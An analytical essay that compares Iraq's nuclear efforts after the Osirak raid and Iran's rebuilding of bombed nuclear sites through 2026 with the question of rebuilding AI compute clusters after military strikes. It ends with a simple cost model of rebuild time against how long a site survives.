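Iraq also continued to pursue plutonium. In 1985, after France declined to rebuild Osirak, Iraq began secretly planning a reactor under the name Project 182, intending to use pumps, heat exchangers and generators salvaged from the ruins. The project never got beyond theoretical studies, and by one account Iraq had largely abandoned it by 1988 because enrichment was taking the resources.

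Outsiders missed most of Iraq's nuclear work after the strike. In 1983 the CIA still wrote that Iraq's weapons programme depended critically on a foreign supplier for a reactor. As Reiter points out, that was true of plutonium but not of the enrichment route Iraq had taken. According to Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, some nuclear sites escaped American bombing during the 1991 Gulf War, partly because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were. Inspectors uncovered the enrichment programme only after Iraq had lost the war and had to let them in.

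At least one warning that Iraq might enrich uranium came before the strike. The physicist André Gsponer writes in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001) that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq meant to use the calutron method. If he was right, Iraq was interested in enrichment two years before Israel bombed the reactor.

### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on new Iraqi sources to make the most careful case that the raid backfired. She finds that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. She concludes that although the programme was grossly inefficient, a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons. In her Belfer Center brief, she adds that Iraq never meant to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak,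 but wanted to gain experience there for a later reactor that inspectors wouldn't visit.

Her claim that no weapons programme existed before the raid is open to some doubt. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a physicist in the programme. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who once wrote an article with Hamza, came to believe that Hamza exaggerated. Before 1981, Iraq probably had an ambition to build a bomb but little organisation behind it. It's also hard to know how much of the programme's later growth the raid caused, because Iraq was fighting a long war with Iran and had reason to want a bomb anyway.

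Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no bomb when it faced an American-led coalition in 1991. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during that war, later thanked the Israelis for making the job easier, and the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak claimed that the raid delayed Iraq's programme by as much as 15 years. In the version of the argument that Reiter considers the best, Jeremy Tamsett holds that losing Osirak pushed Iraq from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where it met problems it couldn't solve.

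Reiter's argument depends partly on how much plutonium Osirak could have made, and the estimates he collects vary enormously. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms, even with a sophisticated design that Iraq may not have been able to build.

| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Tamsett | 25 kg | about 10 weeks |
| Israel | 8 kg | about 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
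| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

Even by the CIA's figure, Iraq would have had 5 kilograms of plutonium by late 1986, well before the Gulf War, if the reactor had started up in late 1981. The Congressional Research Service was far more sceptical and thought one bomb's worth would most likely take 10 to 30 years. Still, given the CIA's figure, the argument that Osirak was a poor source of plutonium is weaker than it first looks, and the case against the raid relies mainly on the claim that somebody would have caught Iraq.

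Reiter argues that to get enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, in view of French technicians and probably cameras. He adds that this would have used more fuel than research required. France, which supplied the fuel, would have noticed and could have stopped supplying it.

Air & Space Forces Magazine, by contrast, calls the inspections worthless, because Iraq could veto inspectors and kept them out of the Italian laboratory. Iraq had also shut the IAEA out for a few months after the Iranian raid, and its agreement to let French technicians inspect the site ran only until 1989. If Saddam had waited, he might have had fewer foreigners to deceive in the two years before the Gulf War. But he would still have needed fuel, which is probably the strongest reason to doubt that Osirak would have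 given him a bomb.

By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, equipment to make more, and plans for 1,000. Jafar thought the centrifuges would be ready in 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have enough material for one bomb. Albright, who also counted the output of the calutrons, estimated enough for two bombs by 1995. When the war began, Iraq was about two to four years from having enough uranium for its first bomb, so "threshold" overstates how close it was. But Tamsett's account requires that Iraq had failed at enrichment, and the timetable doesn't suggest that either.

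Iraq had not finished designing a weapon either. It still had to solve problems with the explosives that compress the bomb's core and make the device small enough for a plane or missile to carry. A plutonium bomb would have posed the same problems, so Reiter thinks Iraq would probably not have had a bomb in 1991 even if Israel had never attacked.

The raid probably slowed Iraq's technical progress, as Braut-Hegghammer says, but mostly on a route to a bomb that France could have blocked by withholding fuel. It also helped turn a loosely run effort into a large one that nobody outside Iraq was watching. Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, and the defeat and inspections that followed, stopped Iraq from building a bomb. Fields thinks that without them Iraq could well have had a nuclear weapons capability by the mid-to-late 1990s.

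### What carries over to AI clusters

A country that imports its accelerators is in much the same position as Iraq. It can rebuild the data centre but can't re-equip it if its supplier refuses to sell. The supplier could also offer to sell only on strict terms, as France did, perhaps requiring monitors at the site or limiting what the owner may train. For an attacker, persuading the supplier takes far fewer resources than another strike. Israel failed to persuade France before the raid, but afterwards France set terms that Iraq wouldn't accept. The United States is much less vulnerable to a foreign supplier's refusal because its companies design most of the leading chips, although it still relies heavily on factories in Taiwan.

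Iraq could partly avoid its dependence on France by changing technology. It bought parts for centrifuges and calutrons from various countries, so no single country could stop it by refusing to sell. A cluster owner has no such alternative, because a hidden cluster needs the same accelerators as a visible one, and in similar numbers. Control over chip sales therefore restricts both. But an owner that already has the chips, or can still buy them, wouldn't have to learn an unfamiliar technology, which took up much of Iraq's time. So although Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower route, a strike on an AI cluster may not have a similar effect.

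The time scale is different too, because AI accelerators, unlike uranium, lose their value quickly. Iraq's secret programme was still unfinished after almost ten years, and accelerators that had waited that long for a building would be nearly worthless. An owner rebuilding in secret has to finish in a few years or keep buying new chips, and large repeat orders are hard to conceal.

A strike on an AI cluster could still change the owner's politics, as the Osirak raid changed Iraq's. The leading AI developers already spend enormous sums, so a seventeenfold increase in staff like Iraq's is hard to imagine. But a government might take over a project from private companies and give it priority for the country's chips and electricity. Work that customers, lenders and foreign contractors had been able to see could then become a state secret. The attacker would know less about the second project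 than about the first, and the strike would have given the owner a stronger reason to finish it.

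## Iran's nuclear sites after sabotage and bombing

In July 2020 an explosion wrecked the hall where Iran assembled centrifuges at its Natanz nuclear complex. Analysts generally attribute the explosion to Israeli sabotage. Later that year Iran announced an underground replacement and began tunnelling into a mountain two kilometres to the south, which analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. Construction crews were still working there in the summer of 2026, according to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026).

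Iraq hid most of what it built after the Osirak raid. Iran has hidden some things too, but it has done much of its repairing and burying in view of commercial satellites. It did this work under the threat that Israel and the United States would bomb again, as both did. The satellite images give a fairly detailed record of which sites Iran rebuilt under that threat and which it left in ruins.

### Sabotage in 2020 and 2021

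Iran needed centrifuges long before the tunnels would be ready, so it kept making them in ordinary buildings. The sabotage continued. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power to the underground enrichment hall at Natanz and damaged centrifuges there. Iran blamed Israel. Within a week it was enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level yet, in an above-ground pilot plant at the same complex.

That June a drone hit a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, by David Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, describes this attack and the 2020 explosion as parts of an Israeli effort to disrupt centrifuge production. Albright, the former weapons inspector who estimated how soon Iraq could have made a bomb, founded the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group whose image analyses are the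 main public source on most of Iran's bombed nuclear sites.

By late January 2022, the IAEA had reported that Iran had moved the Karaj manufacturing work to an unspecified location within its Isfahan nuclear complex. Iran also repaired the Karaj workshop, which resumed making non-rotating centrifuge parts. Iran therefore took about seven months at most to relocate the work, and it ended up with two sites instead of one.

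This arrangement lasted more than three years. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is a short technical step from weapons grade. That month bombs hit both Karaj and the Isfahan complex, so moving the work had not protected it. The buried replacement was still unfinished after almost five years of digging. Given that record, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's estimate that burying a data centre would multiply its construction time looks reasonable.

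### What two wars did to the sites

Israel bombed nuclear and military sites across Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, dropping 12 of its heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom, and two on Natanz. It also fired cruise missiles at the tunnel entrances at Isfahan, where analysts think Iran keeps much of its enriched uranium.

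The second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran together. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in early April, but fighting between the United States and Iran resumed in July and had reached a stalemate by November. The dates in the table come mainly from the Institute's image analyses and, for Pickaxe Mountain, from CSIS.

| Site | First bombing | Visible repair or building | Protection added | Further attack |
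|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz (enrichment) | June 2025 | Almost none; a cover over the ruined pilot plant by June 2026 | Cap over the bomb hole; chillers spread around the grounds, Aug–Sept 2025 | Entrances hit, 1–2 March 2026 |
| Fordow (enrichment) | June 2025 | Bomb holes filled in | Soil in the tunnel entrances; road barriers, May 2026 | None known |
| Isfahan (conversion, storage) | June 2025 | One tunnel entrance reworked, autumn 2025; surface plants left in ruins | Missile barriers by Nov 2025; soil over all three entrances by Feb 2026 | Likely defence site nearby damaged, 28 Feb–6 March 2026 |
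| Pickaxe Mountain (purpose disputed) | None | Construction since 2020, with the busiest roads in 2026 | Perimeter wall, harder entrances, more soil by Sept 2026 | None reported by 3 Dec 2026 |
| Taleghan 2 (explosives testing) | October 2024 | Rebuilding from May 2025, and again from June 2026 | Concrete shell and earth; canopy by Sept 2026 | About 11 March 2026; headquarters hit 24 March–1 April |
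| Behjatabad (purpose unknown) | None | New construction since Dec 2025 | Tunnels, wall, checkpoints | None known |

### The enrichment plants

Five months after the first war, Albright and his co-authors judged that Iran had made minimal progress in restoring what it had lost. At Natanz, Iran had filled and capped the hole above the main enrichment hall, but it had not repaired any buildings, and the power supply was still in ruins. The only notable activity was that Iran had spread at least 19 chillers around the complex, probably so that another strike would not destroy them all. Chillers are expensive and hard to replace, and an AI cluster depends on them too. But an operator can disperse them this way only while the plant is shut down, because they have to be connected to cool anything.

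At Fordow, Iran built roads to the bomb holes and briefly put up a crane, probably to assess the damage. Then it filled in the holes and removed the equipment. The tunnel entrances stayed full of soil.

The surface plants at Isfahan were in no better condition. One of them had made the uranium gas that centrifuges spin, so Iran could not sustain enrichment for long without replacing that plant. At the tunnels, however, Iran cleared the northern entrance and built thick barriers in front of it, apparently to stop a missile from flying straight in. The entrance seemed to be open on 20 November 2025. Albright and colleagues thought the tunnels were the most likely place for something of very high value, such as the enriched uranium or a new enrichment plant.

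Iran then closed the site again. *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions* (Delrue, 2026) reported on 18 February, ten days before the war began, that Iran had buried all three entrances. Burying an entrance makes the contents harder to bomb and harder for raiders or inspectors to reach, but it also stops the owner from using the site. Iran seems to have put protecting what it still had there ahead of restarting work.

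The new war damaged the sites further, and Iran did little rebuilding. Satellite images showed two strikes on access points to the underground plant at Natanz in the first days of March. Albright could not tell whether American or Israeli forces were responsible, Malay Mail (2026) reported. *Damage Identified Near the Esfahan Nuclear Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2026) describes a damaged site that probably helped to defend the complex. In late June Iran still had not restored the routes into the Natanz halls, and the Isfahan entrances remained under soil, according to Ynet's *Satellite images show Iran rebuilding suspected nuclear weapons site* (2026). Iran had also put obstacles on the approach roads to Fordow, forcing vehicles to make a series of sharp turns.

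Some capacity may have survived. The Institute has identified a hardened, partly underground structure at Natanz that appears intact and that Iran probably meant for large-scale enrichment (Gulf News, *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran’s deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain*, 2026).

### Taleghan 2

The clearest restrike was on a much smaller site, Taleghan 2, a building in the Parchin military complex about 30 kilometres south-east of Tehran. In the early 2000s it housed a chamber for testing high explosives under the Amad Plan, Iran's secret nuclear weapons programme, which Iran shut down in 2003. Such tests help in designing the explosives that compress a bomb's core. Iran denies ever having sought a bomb.

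Israel destroyed the building in late October 2024, when it struck about 20 targets in response to an Iranian missile attack. L'Orient Today's *Satellite images show Iran repairing and fortifying sites amid US tensions* describes apparent reconstruction in images from 6 November 2024, within two weeks of the raid, but the Institute dates the rebuilding to mid-May 2025. The earlier activity may therefore have been mostly clearance.

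An image in the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Construction Identified at Taleghan 2* shows new auxiliary buildings at the site just before the June 2025 war. Israel did not hit them during its 12 days of bombing, which is what one would expect from an attacker that waits until a site is worth more.

Iran built quickly after that war. By November 2025 the site had a hall about 40 metres long and 17 metres wide, with a cylinder inside, 36 metres by 12, that could have been a vessel for containing explosions. Iran then encased the hall in concrete. By mid-January the concrete covered nearly everything, and Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2026), in *Concrete Sarcophagus at Taleghan 2 Nears Completion*, called the facility unrecognisable. They saw a high wall round the site, a concrete-mixing plant inside it, and heaps of earth on the hill above, ready to bury the shell.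 Iran had also reactivated an abandoned anti-aircraft gun position nearby and built two more.

None of this saved Taleghan 2. When the second war began, bombs hit other parts of Parchin first, and the building was still untouched on 6 March, according to The War Zone's *Did B-2s Just Drop GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrators* (2026). An image taken on 11 March shows three holes in its roof. The Israeli military claimed the strike the next day and said Iran had used the compound to advance "critical capabilities for developing nuclear weapons", according to Arab News' *Israel claims it struck Iranian nuclear arms site* (2026).

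The explosion inside brought down a protective wall, and the shock wave levelled a support building. Another raid, between 24 March and 1 April, destroyed the site's headquarters. The cylinder was probably destroyed too.

Iran had spent about ten months rebuilding Taleghan 2, and Israel bombed it less than 17 months after the first raid. The Institute had described the site in November as nearly complete but not yet operational. No public evidence shows that it ever started working, so Iran may have gained nothing from the rebuilding.

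Iran nevertheless resumed work. The Indian Express' *Is Iran rebuilding it’s nuclear facilities razed by US?* (2026) relays the Institute's account of the early weeks. By 12 June, Iran had covered the holes with dirt, and within a week it had brought in trucks and a large crane. On 22 June, there was screening over the holes and fresh concrete at one corner. By 7 July, workers appeared to be laying steel mesh across the openings before sealing them with concrete.

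Iran started the first rebuilding more than six months after the attack, by the Institute's dating, and the second after about three months. The difference isn't a fair measure of how much faster Iran had become, because in 2026 it was patching a damaged shell rather than building a hall from scratch.

Images from 13 September show a large tarpaulin over the building, with cement mixers, bulldozers and cranes at work around it. Iran had also added a concrete apron to strengthen one side against blasts. *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site* (Fabian, 2026) quotes the Institute wondering "why Iran keeps rebuilding it".

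Anyone can still see that Iran is rebuilding Taleghan 2, but the canopy makes it harder to tell whether the roof is finished or the equipment has arrived. An attacker that wants to strike shortly before a site starts working needs that information. A cluster's owner could also put up canopies to hide its progress, but the arrival of thousands of racks and the power lines to run them would be harder to disguise.

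### Pickaxe Mountain and Behjatabad

As far as is publicly known, nobody has bombed Pickaxe Mountain. Iran said in 2020 that the tunnels would hold a plant for assembling several thousand centrifuges a year. The Institute thinks the halls are large enough for an enrichment plant as well, and CSIS says Iran might also move weapons-related research there. The IAEA has asked to visit, but Iran has never let it in.

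Analysts disagreed at first about whether the 2025 war had changed the pace of work. That autumn, CSIS reported that construction had sped up. *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) examined much the same fences and tunnel entrances and concluded that the project was near its end and had not accelerated.

CSIS has stronger evidence for 2026, from a comparison of six years of satellite radar images. These images record how strongly the ground reflects a signal, so they show new roads, concrete and heavy traffic, even at night or through cloud. The roads at Pickaxe Mountain were busier in 2026 than at any time since work began. Iran had paved them, raised and reinforced the tunnel entrances, and started removing the heaps of excavated rock, which suggests the builders had moved on from digging to fitting out the interior.

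CSIS doubts that the site is ready to enrich uranium, because construction was continuing, security inside the perimeter had not increased, and the only vehicles in view belonged to the builders. CSIS could not confirm or refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain in autumn 2025.

The Institute's account from September is different. By 11 September, Iran had added another layer of soil over the tunnel entrances, and mounds of earth still blocked the roads to the western ones. *Иран крие бързото възстановяване на подземен обект, свързван с ядрени оръжия* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports that the Institute concluded the complex was not in normal use but probably still held valuable equipment or material. CSIS's closest images date from July and early August, so Iran may have sealed the site later in the summer. Donald Trump had given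 it a reason to do so on 21 July, when he said American forces would be hitting the area "pretty soon".

They had not done so by early December. *Trump urges Israel to not strike Iran until new government formed* (Phillips, 2026) describes an interview in which Trump still called the mountain a potential target. On 26 November he said the United States would "definitely" hit the mountain if it resumed large-scale attacks, though he added that it had seen no real activity there lately. The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 278*, from the start of December, reports that intensive operations were still on hold while the two sides traded smaller strikes and blockaded each other's shipping.

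Depth may be one reason for the restraint. Analysts estimate that the halls lie under 80 to 100 metres of granite, while the heaviest American conventional bomb can reportedly penetrate about 60 metres. The depth estimates are uncertain because they are based on the volume of excavated rock, which is the same whether a tunnel slopes up or down. CSIS still thinks such bombs might not destroy the halls, and the United States has few of them left after 2025.

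Four days before the second war, the Pentagon signed an emergency contract to repair an underground test site in New Mexico, and people familiar with the plan told CNN that the aim was to find ways of attacking Iran's deepest facilities, according to Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026).

The site may also have been spared because there has been little inside worth destroying. Albright and his co-authors suggest this for June 2025, when the site was not yet operating. Its survival therefore doesn't prove that burial deters an attack. The evidence would be stronger if Iran began enriching uranium there and the United States still did not strike.

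Behjatabad, a newer and more obscure site, lies between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, about 62 kilometres from each. Construction first became visible in December 2025, between the two wars, and a new road followed within a month. One tunnel was under construction by April 2026 and another about two months later. Images from 24 November show a perimeter wall, several checkpoints and at least four active tunnel entrances. The Institute calls the pace unusually fast and says it can't rule out a nuclear purpose.

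In *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026), Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute said that the site might be a missile base, since its tunnel entrances resemble those at other bases, but that it was too early to tell. Construction had been visible for almost a year before the Institute publicly identified the site. Intelligence agencies may have noticed it much sooner, but the delay suggests that a state can get further with construction at a new site than at one its enemies already photograph every week.

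### The June memorandum

On 17 June 2026 the United States and Iran reached a memorandum of understanding, an interim deal meant to last 60 days while they negotiated a final one. According to Ynet, Iran repeated its pledge not to acquire or build nuclear weapons and promised not to advance its nuclear work during that time. The United States promised, among other things, not to impose new sanctions. In the text quoted by CSIS, Iran agreed to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program".

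The Institute reads this as a ban on new construction at any nuclear-related site, including Pickaxe Mountain. That is a natural reading, but the quoted sentence doesn't mention construction. Iran had been building at Pickaxe Mountain for almost six years, so it could claim that building was the status quo. It could also say that Taleghan 2 was a conventional military site and therefore outside the deal. Ynet says only that the work at Taleghan 2 could be a breach.

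Iran kept building at both sites. Outsiders knew within about three weeks because images of the work were on sale. But monitoring a freeze is of little use if the two sides haven't agreed where work must stop and what counts as work. For the first few days, filling a bomb hole to keep out the rain looks similar to pouring a reinforced roof over it. An agreement about a damaged cluster would have to settle whether the owner may clear rubble, make the site safe and restore its power.

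The deal broke down in July, apparently for other reasons. The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly rebuilding sites* (2026) attributes the renewed fighting to disputes over the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea route for much of the Gulf's oil. Trump ordered new strikes, said the ceasefire was essentially "over", and resumed the naval blockade of Iranian ports that he had lifted for the talks. His threat against Pickaxe Mountain came after the fighting had restarted.

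Diplomacy over the nuclear sites has not recovered. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to cooperate, the first such referral in 20 years. Iran replied by accusing Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' authority as cover for attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran's nuclear site* (2026). Saddam Hussein had feared inspectors for much the same reason. On 1 December Trump said of a deal with Iran, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer", according to Ya Libnan's *Iran vows to break stalemate* (2026).

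### Why Iran rebuilt some sites and left others

Fear of another strike explains much of what Iran did. It is the obvious reason to disperse chillers and fill tunnels with earth, and it may also have kept Iran from gathering its surviving equipment and uranium in one place. Albright and colleagues pointed out in October 2025 that Iran could move them into Pickaxe Mountain, but would first have to dig them out of the rubble and drive them to a closely watched site, exposed to attack the whole way. But fear alone can't explain why Iran returned to Taleghan 2 after March 2026, when it had already lost that building twice.

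A shortage of parts better explains the difference between the sites. Taleghan 2 is mostly concrete, steel and earth, which Iran has plenty of. An enrichment plant needs many precisely made centrifuges and a supply of uranium gas, and Iran's facilities for producing both are in ruins. The conversion plant at Isfahan relied heavily on imported equipment that is now under sanctions, and the UN restored its own sanctions in 2025.

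Iran has also rapidly repaired bridges, a port and missile bases. At one base in western Iran, a newly paved road led to the entrance within weeks of an attack. An Israeli official quoted by The Wall Street Journal thought Iran could rebuild almost everything the bombing had hit.

A shortage of parts doesn't fully explain why the halls at Natanz remained shut. At Dezful, in the south-west, strikes buried the entrance to a missile base in March 2026, and Iran was digging it out a few months later. It could presumably have done the same at Natanz, if only to see what was left. The likeliest explanation is that Iran had little to gain from reopening the halls without new centrifuges, and doing so might have drawn another strike. At Dezful it could expect to recover something it would use straight away.

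If the owner of a ruined cluster put up a new building, a rival might likewise strike it on the assumption that accelerators were coming, even if the owner had none to install.

Some work that looks like rebuilding is salvage or the removal of evidence. At the Shahid Meysami research centre near Karaj, which Israel says supplied materials for weapons work, Iran demolished damaged buildings and sorted what remained into piles. It removed cooling units from the wrecked headquarters of its military research organisation. At another site in Tehran, it razed a physics institute and carted away the rubble. The Institute notes that clearing a site could be the first stage of rebuilding or a way to leave future inspectors nothing to find. Trucks and cranes on a bombed site are therefore weak evidence of what the owner intends. The same would be true at a ruined data centre, where the first crews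 might only be recovering chips that still work.

Bargaining seems to be the weakest explanation for what Iran has and hasn't rebuilt. Iran might leave its enrichment plants in ruins as a concession, or keep building to have something to trade away. Trump has treated Pickaxe Mountain as part of the negotiations. Arab News' *Is Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?* reports his warning that he may strike it if there is no agreement. But if construction were mainly a bargaining tool, its pace should have changed as talks began and ended. CSIS dates the surge in construction there to January 2026, before the war and five months before the memorandum, and the work continued while the memorandum was in force. Refusing inspections may give Iran more leverage than any building does, since nobody can now verify where its uranium is.

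### What the images leave open

All of this rests on overhead imagery, which can date a road or a concrete roof to within a few days but can't show what is happening in a tunnel. At Natanz, analysts could not establish whether anyone had entered the underground halls since June 2025. The lack of visible work there is good evidence that Iran had not restored the plant, because a working plant needs power and cooling on the surface, but it is much weaker evidence that Iran had not removed anything.

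A site's purpose is even harder to determine from images. Taleghan 2's history makes it reasonable to worry that the site might be for testing nuclear weapon explosives, but in January 2026 Albright and colleagues said they couldn't determine its purpose from the images. The public record is also uneven because analysts buy images of places they already suspect, so a site that nobody suspects can stay out of the record for a long time.

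### Did rebuilding bring the second strike?

Israeli officials described the March 2026 attack on Taleghan 2 as a way to stop Iran from restoring and reusing the site, according to i24NEWS's *Satellite imagery shows heavy damage at Iranian nuclear test facility*. The Jerusalem Post likewise presents the attack as a result of Iran's continued rebuilding. This is surely right in one sense, because Israel would have had little reason to bomb the site if it had remained an empty ruin.

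But the attack came in the second week of a general war. The Israeli military says it dropped more than 18,000 bombs on Iran, and the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff claimed that the campaign had hit nearly 80% of Iran's nuclear industry. In a bombing campaign that large, almost any site connected to weapons was in danger. The March 2026 strikes also don't closely match where Iran was rebuilding. Natanz was attacked though Iran had repaired almost nothing there, while Pickaxe Mountain, the busiest construction site, was not hit.

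Israel's behavior before the war is more informative. Iran worked on Taleghan 2 for about nine months before the war began in February 2026, and the two countries were openly at war for only 12 days of that time, in June 2025. Israel knew where the building was and had already destroyed it once, but didn't bomb it again until it was bombing hundreds of other targets. The first raid, in October 2024, had also been part of a larger operation.

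The likely reason is that a peacetime raid on one building risks starting a war, and the attacker has to weigh that whole risk against the value of a single target. Once a war is under way, hitting one more building adds little risk, so a rebuilt site that wasn't worth a separate attack can become worth bombing.

Rebuilding may have contributed to the war. Israel and the United States gave Iran's nuclear programme as one of their reasons for attacking (Khaleej Times, *Satellite imagery shows apparent attack on Iranian nuclear site, report says*, 2026), and the concrete construction at Parchin can only have strengthened their suspicions. Public evidence cannot establish how much the rebuilding mattered compared with Iran's missiles, its uranium stockpile and the other disputes.

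It is too early to tell whether the second rebuilding of Taleghan 2 will escape attack. By mid-September Iran had been working there for three months, two of them during renewed fighting, and no third strike had been reported. But that fighting was mainly with the United States, and in November Trump was still telling Israel not to attack. If the first rebuilding is any guide, construction alone won't prompt another strike. The danger will come if Israel goes to war with Iran again, perhaps for an unrelated reason, when the site is nearly finished.

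## What fast replacement is worth when strikes can recur

Rebuilding Taleghan 2 in five months instead of ten would have given Iran about five months of use if Israel was going to bomb in March 2026 anyway because that was when the war came. But if Israel was going to bomb whenever the site was nearly ready, Iran would only have lost the rebuilt structure sooner.

The owner of a ruined cluster faces the same uncertainty with far more money at stake. A simple model helps show when faster replacement is worth paying for.

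### The basic model

The model is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Each rebuild costs C and takes R months. The site then produces value v each month for H months, until the next strike disables it and the owner starts again. The site therefore works for a share of the time equal to

H / (R + H)

and the owner's average net gain per month is

(vH − C) / (R + H)

The numerator, vH − C, is the owner's profit or loss on one full cycle of rebuilding and use. The rebuild time R appears only in the denominator, so it affects how often the owner makes that profit or loss, but not its size. If vH is less than C, a shorter rebuild time makes the owner lose money at a higher rate.

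If a rebuild costs $10 billion and a working site is worth $1 billion a month, the site has to work for 10 months to repay the cost of rebuilding it.

| Survival time (H) | Share of time working, 12-month rebuild | Net gain per month, 12-month rebuild | Share of time working, 6-month rebuild | Net gain per month, 6-month rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | −$0.22 billion | 50% | −$0.33 billion |
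| 10 months | 45% | 0 | 63% | 0 |
| 24 months | 67% | $0.39 billion | 80% | $0.47 billion |
| 48 months | 80% | $0.63 billion | 89% | $0.70 billion |

In the first row, halving the rebuild time raises the share of time the site is working from a third to a half, but it also makes the loss 50% bigger. Hours of operation are therefore a misleading measure of success. An owner that expects the site to last only six months shouldn't rebuild there at any speed.

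That conclusion depends on v, which has to include the cluster's value to national security as well as to customers. A government that valued the cluster at $2 billion a month would come out ahead even with only six months of use. A government would also be tempted to pick a high number to justify a rebuild it already wanted.

The model also estimates the value of rebuilding faster. If the site survives 24 months, an owner with a 12-month rebuild could pay up to $2.3 billion extra per rebuild to finish in six months, or about $0.39 billion for each month saved. Without the threat of further strikes, each month saved would be worth the full $1 billion. The threat therefore cuts the value of speed by more than half, even though the site is still profitable.

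### Whose timetable the strikes follow

In the model, the next strike comes a set number of months after the site reopens. But the timing may not depend on the reopening. An attacker may need 18 months to replace its munitions, for example, or may strike only when a wider war breaks out.

Suppose the attacker strikes every 18 months whatever the owner does. A 12-month rebuild leaves six months of use and loses $0.22 billion a month, as before, while a six-month rebuild leaves 12 months of use and gains $0.11 billion a month. Rebuilding faster now turns a loss into a profit because each month saved in construction becomes a month of operation.

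Taleghan 2 fits this second version better than the first, since Israel left the building alone until it was at war with Iran again. But this is only one case, and an attacker might watch a gigawatt cluster more closely than a test building. The attacker may also strike sooner if the owner rebuilds faster. In the basic model, an owner that cuts its rebuild time from 12 months to six gains nothing if this brings the next strike forward from month 24 to month 20.

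Computer security researchers have studied a similar contest in a game called FlipIt. A defender and an attacker compete for a resource such as a server, and either can seize it at any time by accepting a penalty. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) uses a version in which each player moves at regular intervals. A player holds the resource only a quarter of the time if it moves half as often as its opponent. Speed is valuable here because the attacker keeps to its own schedule. However, FlipIt describes a stolen password better than a ruined building, because control changes hands instantly and a player may not notice the loss.

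*Flip the Cloud* (2015), which applies FlipIt to control of a cloud computing system, considers a case in which the attacker benefits from controlling the system but the defender doesn't. The defender never tries to take the system back, so the attacker has to move only once. The owner of a cluster is in the same position if it expects vH to be less than C. A single strike could then remove the site for good, as long as the attacker convinces the owner that a second would come within 10 months of reopening.

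An owner that can recover quickly may deter the first strike. *A Dynamic Game Approach to Strategic Design of Secure and Resilient Infrastructure* (2019) models a defender who builds a network with some spare links, an attacker who cuts links, and a delay before the defender adds new ones. Each side's payoff depends on how much of a fixed period the network stays connected. If the defender can recover well enough, the attacker has less incentive to attack, much like in the earlier restrike example with the nine-month owner. But the paper also finds that when attacks are cheap, the defender needs to invest more in protecting the network beforehand. Faster recovery costs money too, so the designer has to choose protection and recovery together. The game has only one attack and one recovery, so it can't represent an owner that loses money on every cycle.

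### Strikes during construction

So far the attacker has left the building site alone. Suppose instead that it might strike at any point during construction, with a constant hazard of 10% a month. (The hazard is the chance of a strike now, given that none has come yet.) The chance of finishing without being hit is

exp(−0.1R)

which is about 30% for a 12-month rebuild and 55% for a six-month one. Speed helps here by shortening the time that the unfinished site is exposed.

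Building faster lowers the expected cost when strikes can recur. If the owner spends evenly through construction and every strike sends the builders back to the start, the 12-month project takes 23 months and costs $19.3 billion on average, counting failed attempts. The six-month project takes about eight months and costs $13.7 billion. If the finished site then survives 24 months, the slow builder gains $0.10 billion a month and the fast builder gains $0.32 billion. If it survives 16 months, the slow builder loses money while the fast builder still makes a profit.

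These figures probably overstate the cost of early strikes, because the accelerators arrive late in construction. A constant hazard is also the wrong assumption for an attacker that chooses when to strike. If it always strikes just before opening day, it destroys the project whether construction takes six months or 12. H is then zero, and the owner loses $0.83 billion a month by building slowly or $1.67 billion by building fast. Building fast helps mainly against an attacker that can't choose when to strike, perhaps because it has to wait for a war or for another government's permission to use its airspace.

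### A slower, protected site

The owner could instead build a site that is harder to destroy. Suppose a protected site costs $20 billion, takes 24 months to build, and then works for 48 months. It yields $0.39 billion a month, the same as the visible site that takes 12 months to rebuild and survives for 24.

A six-month visible rebuild does better than this only if the cluster then survives for more than about 20 months, which is only four months less than a 12-month visible rebuild needs. So the fast builder can do without most of the protection, but it still needs a long peace after each reopening.

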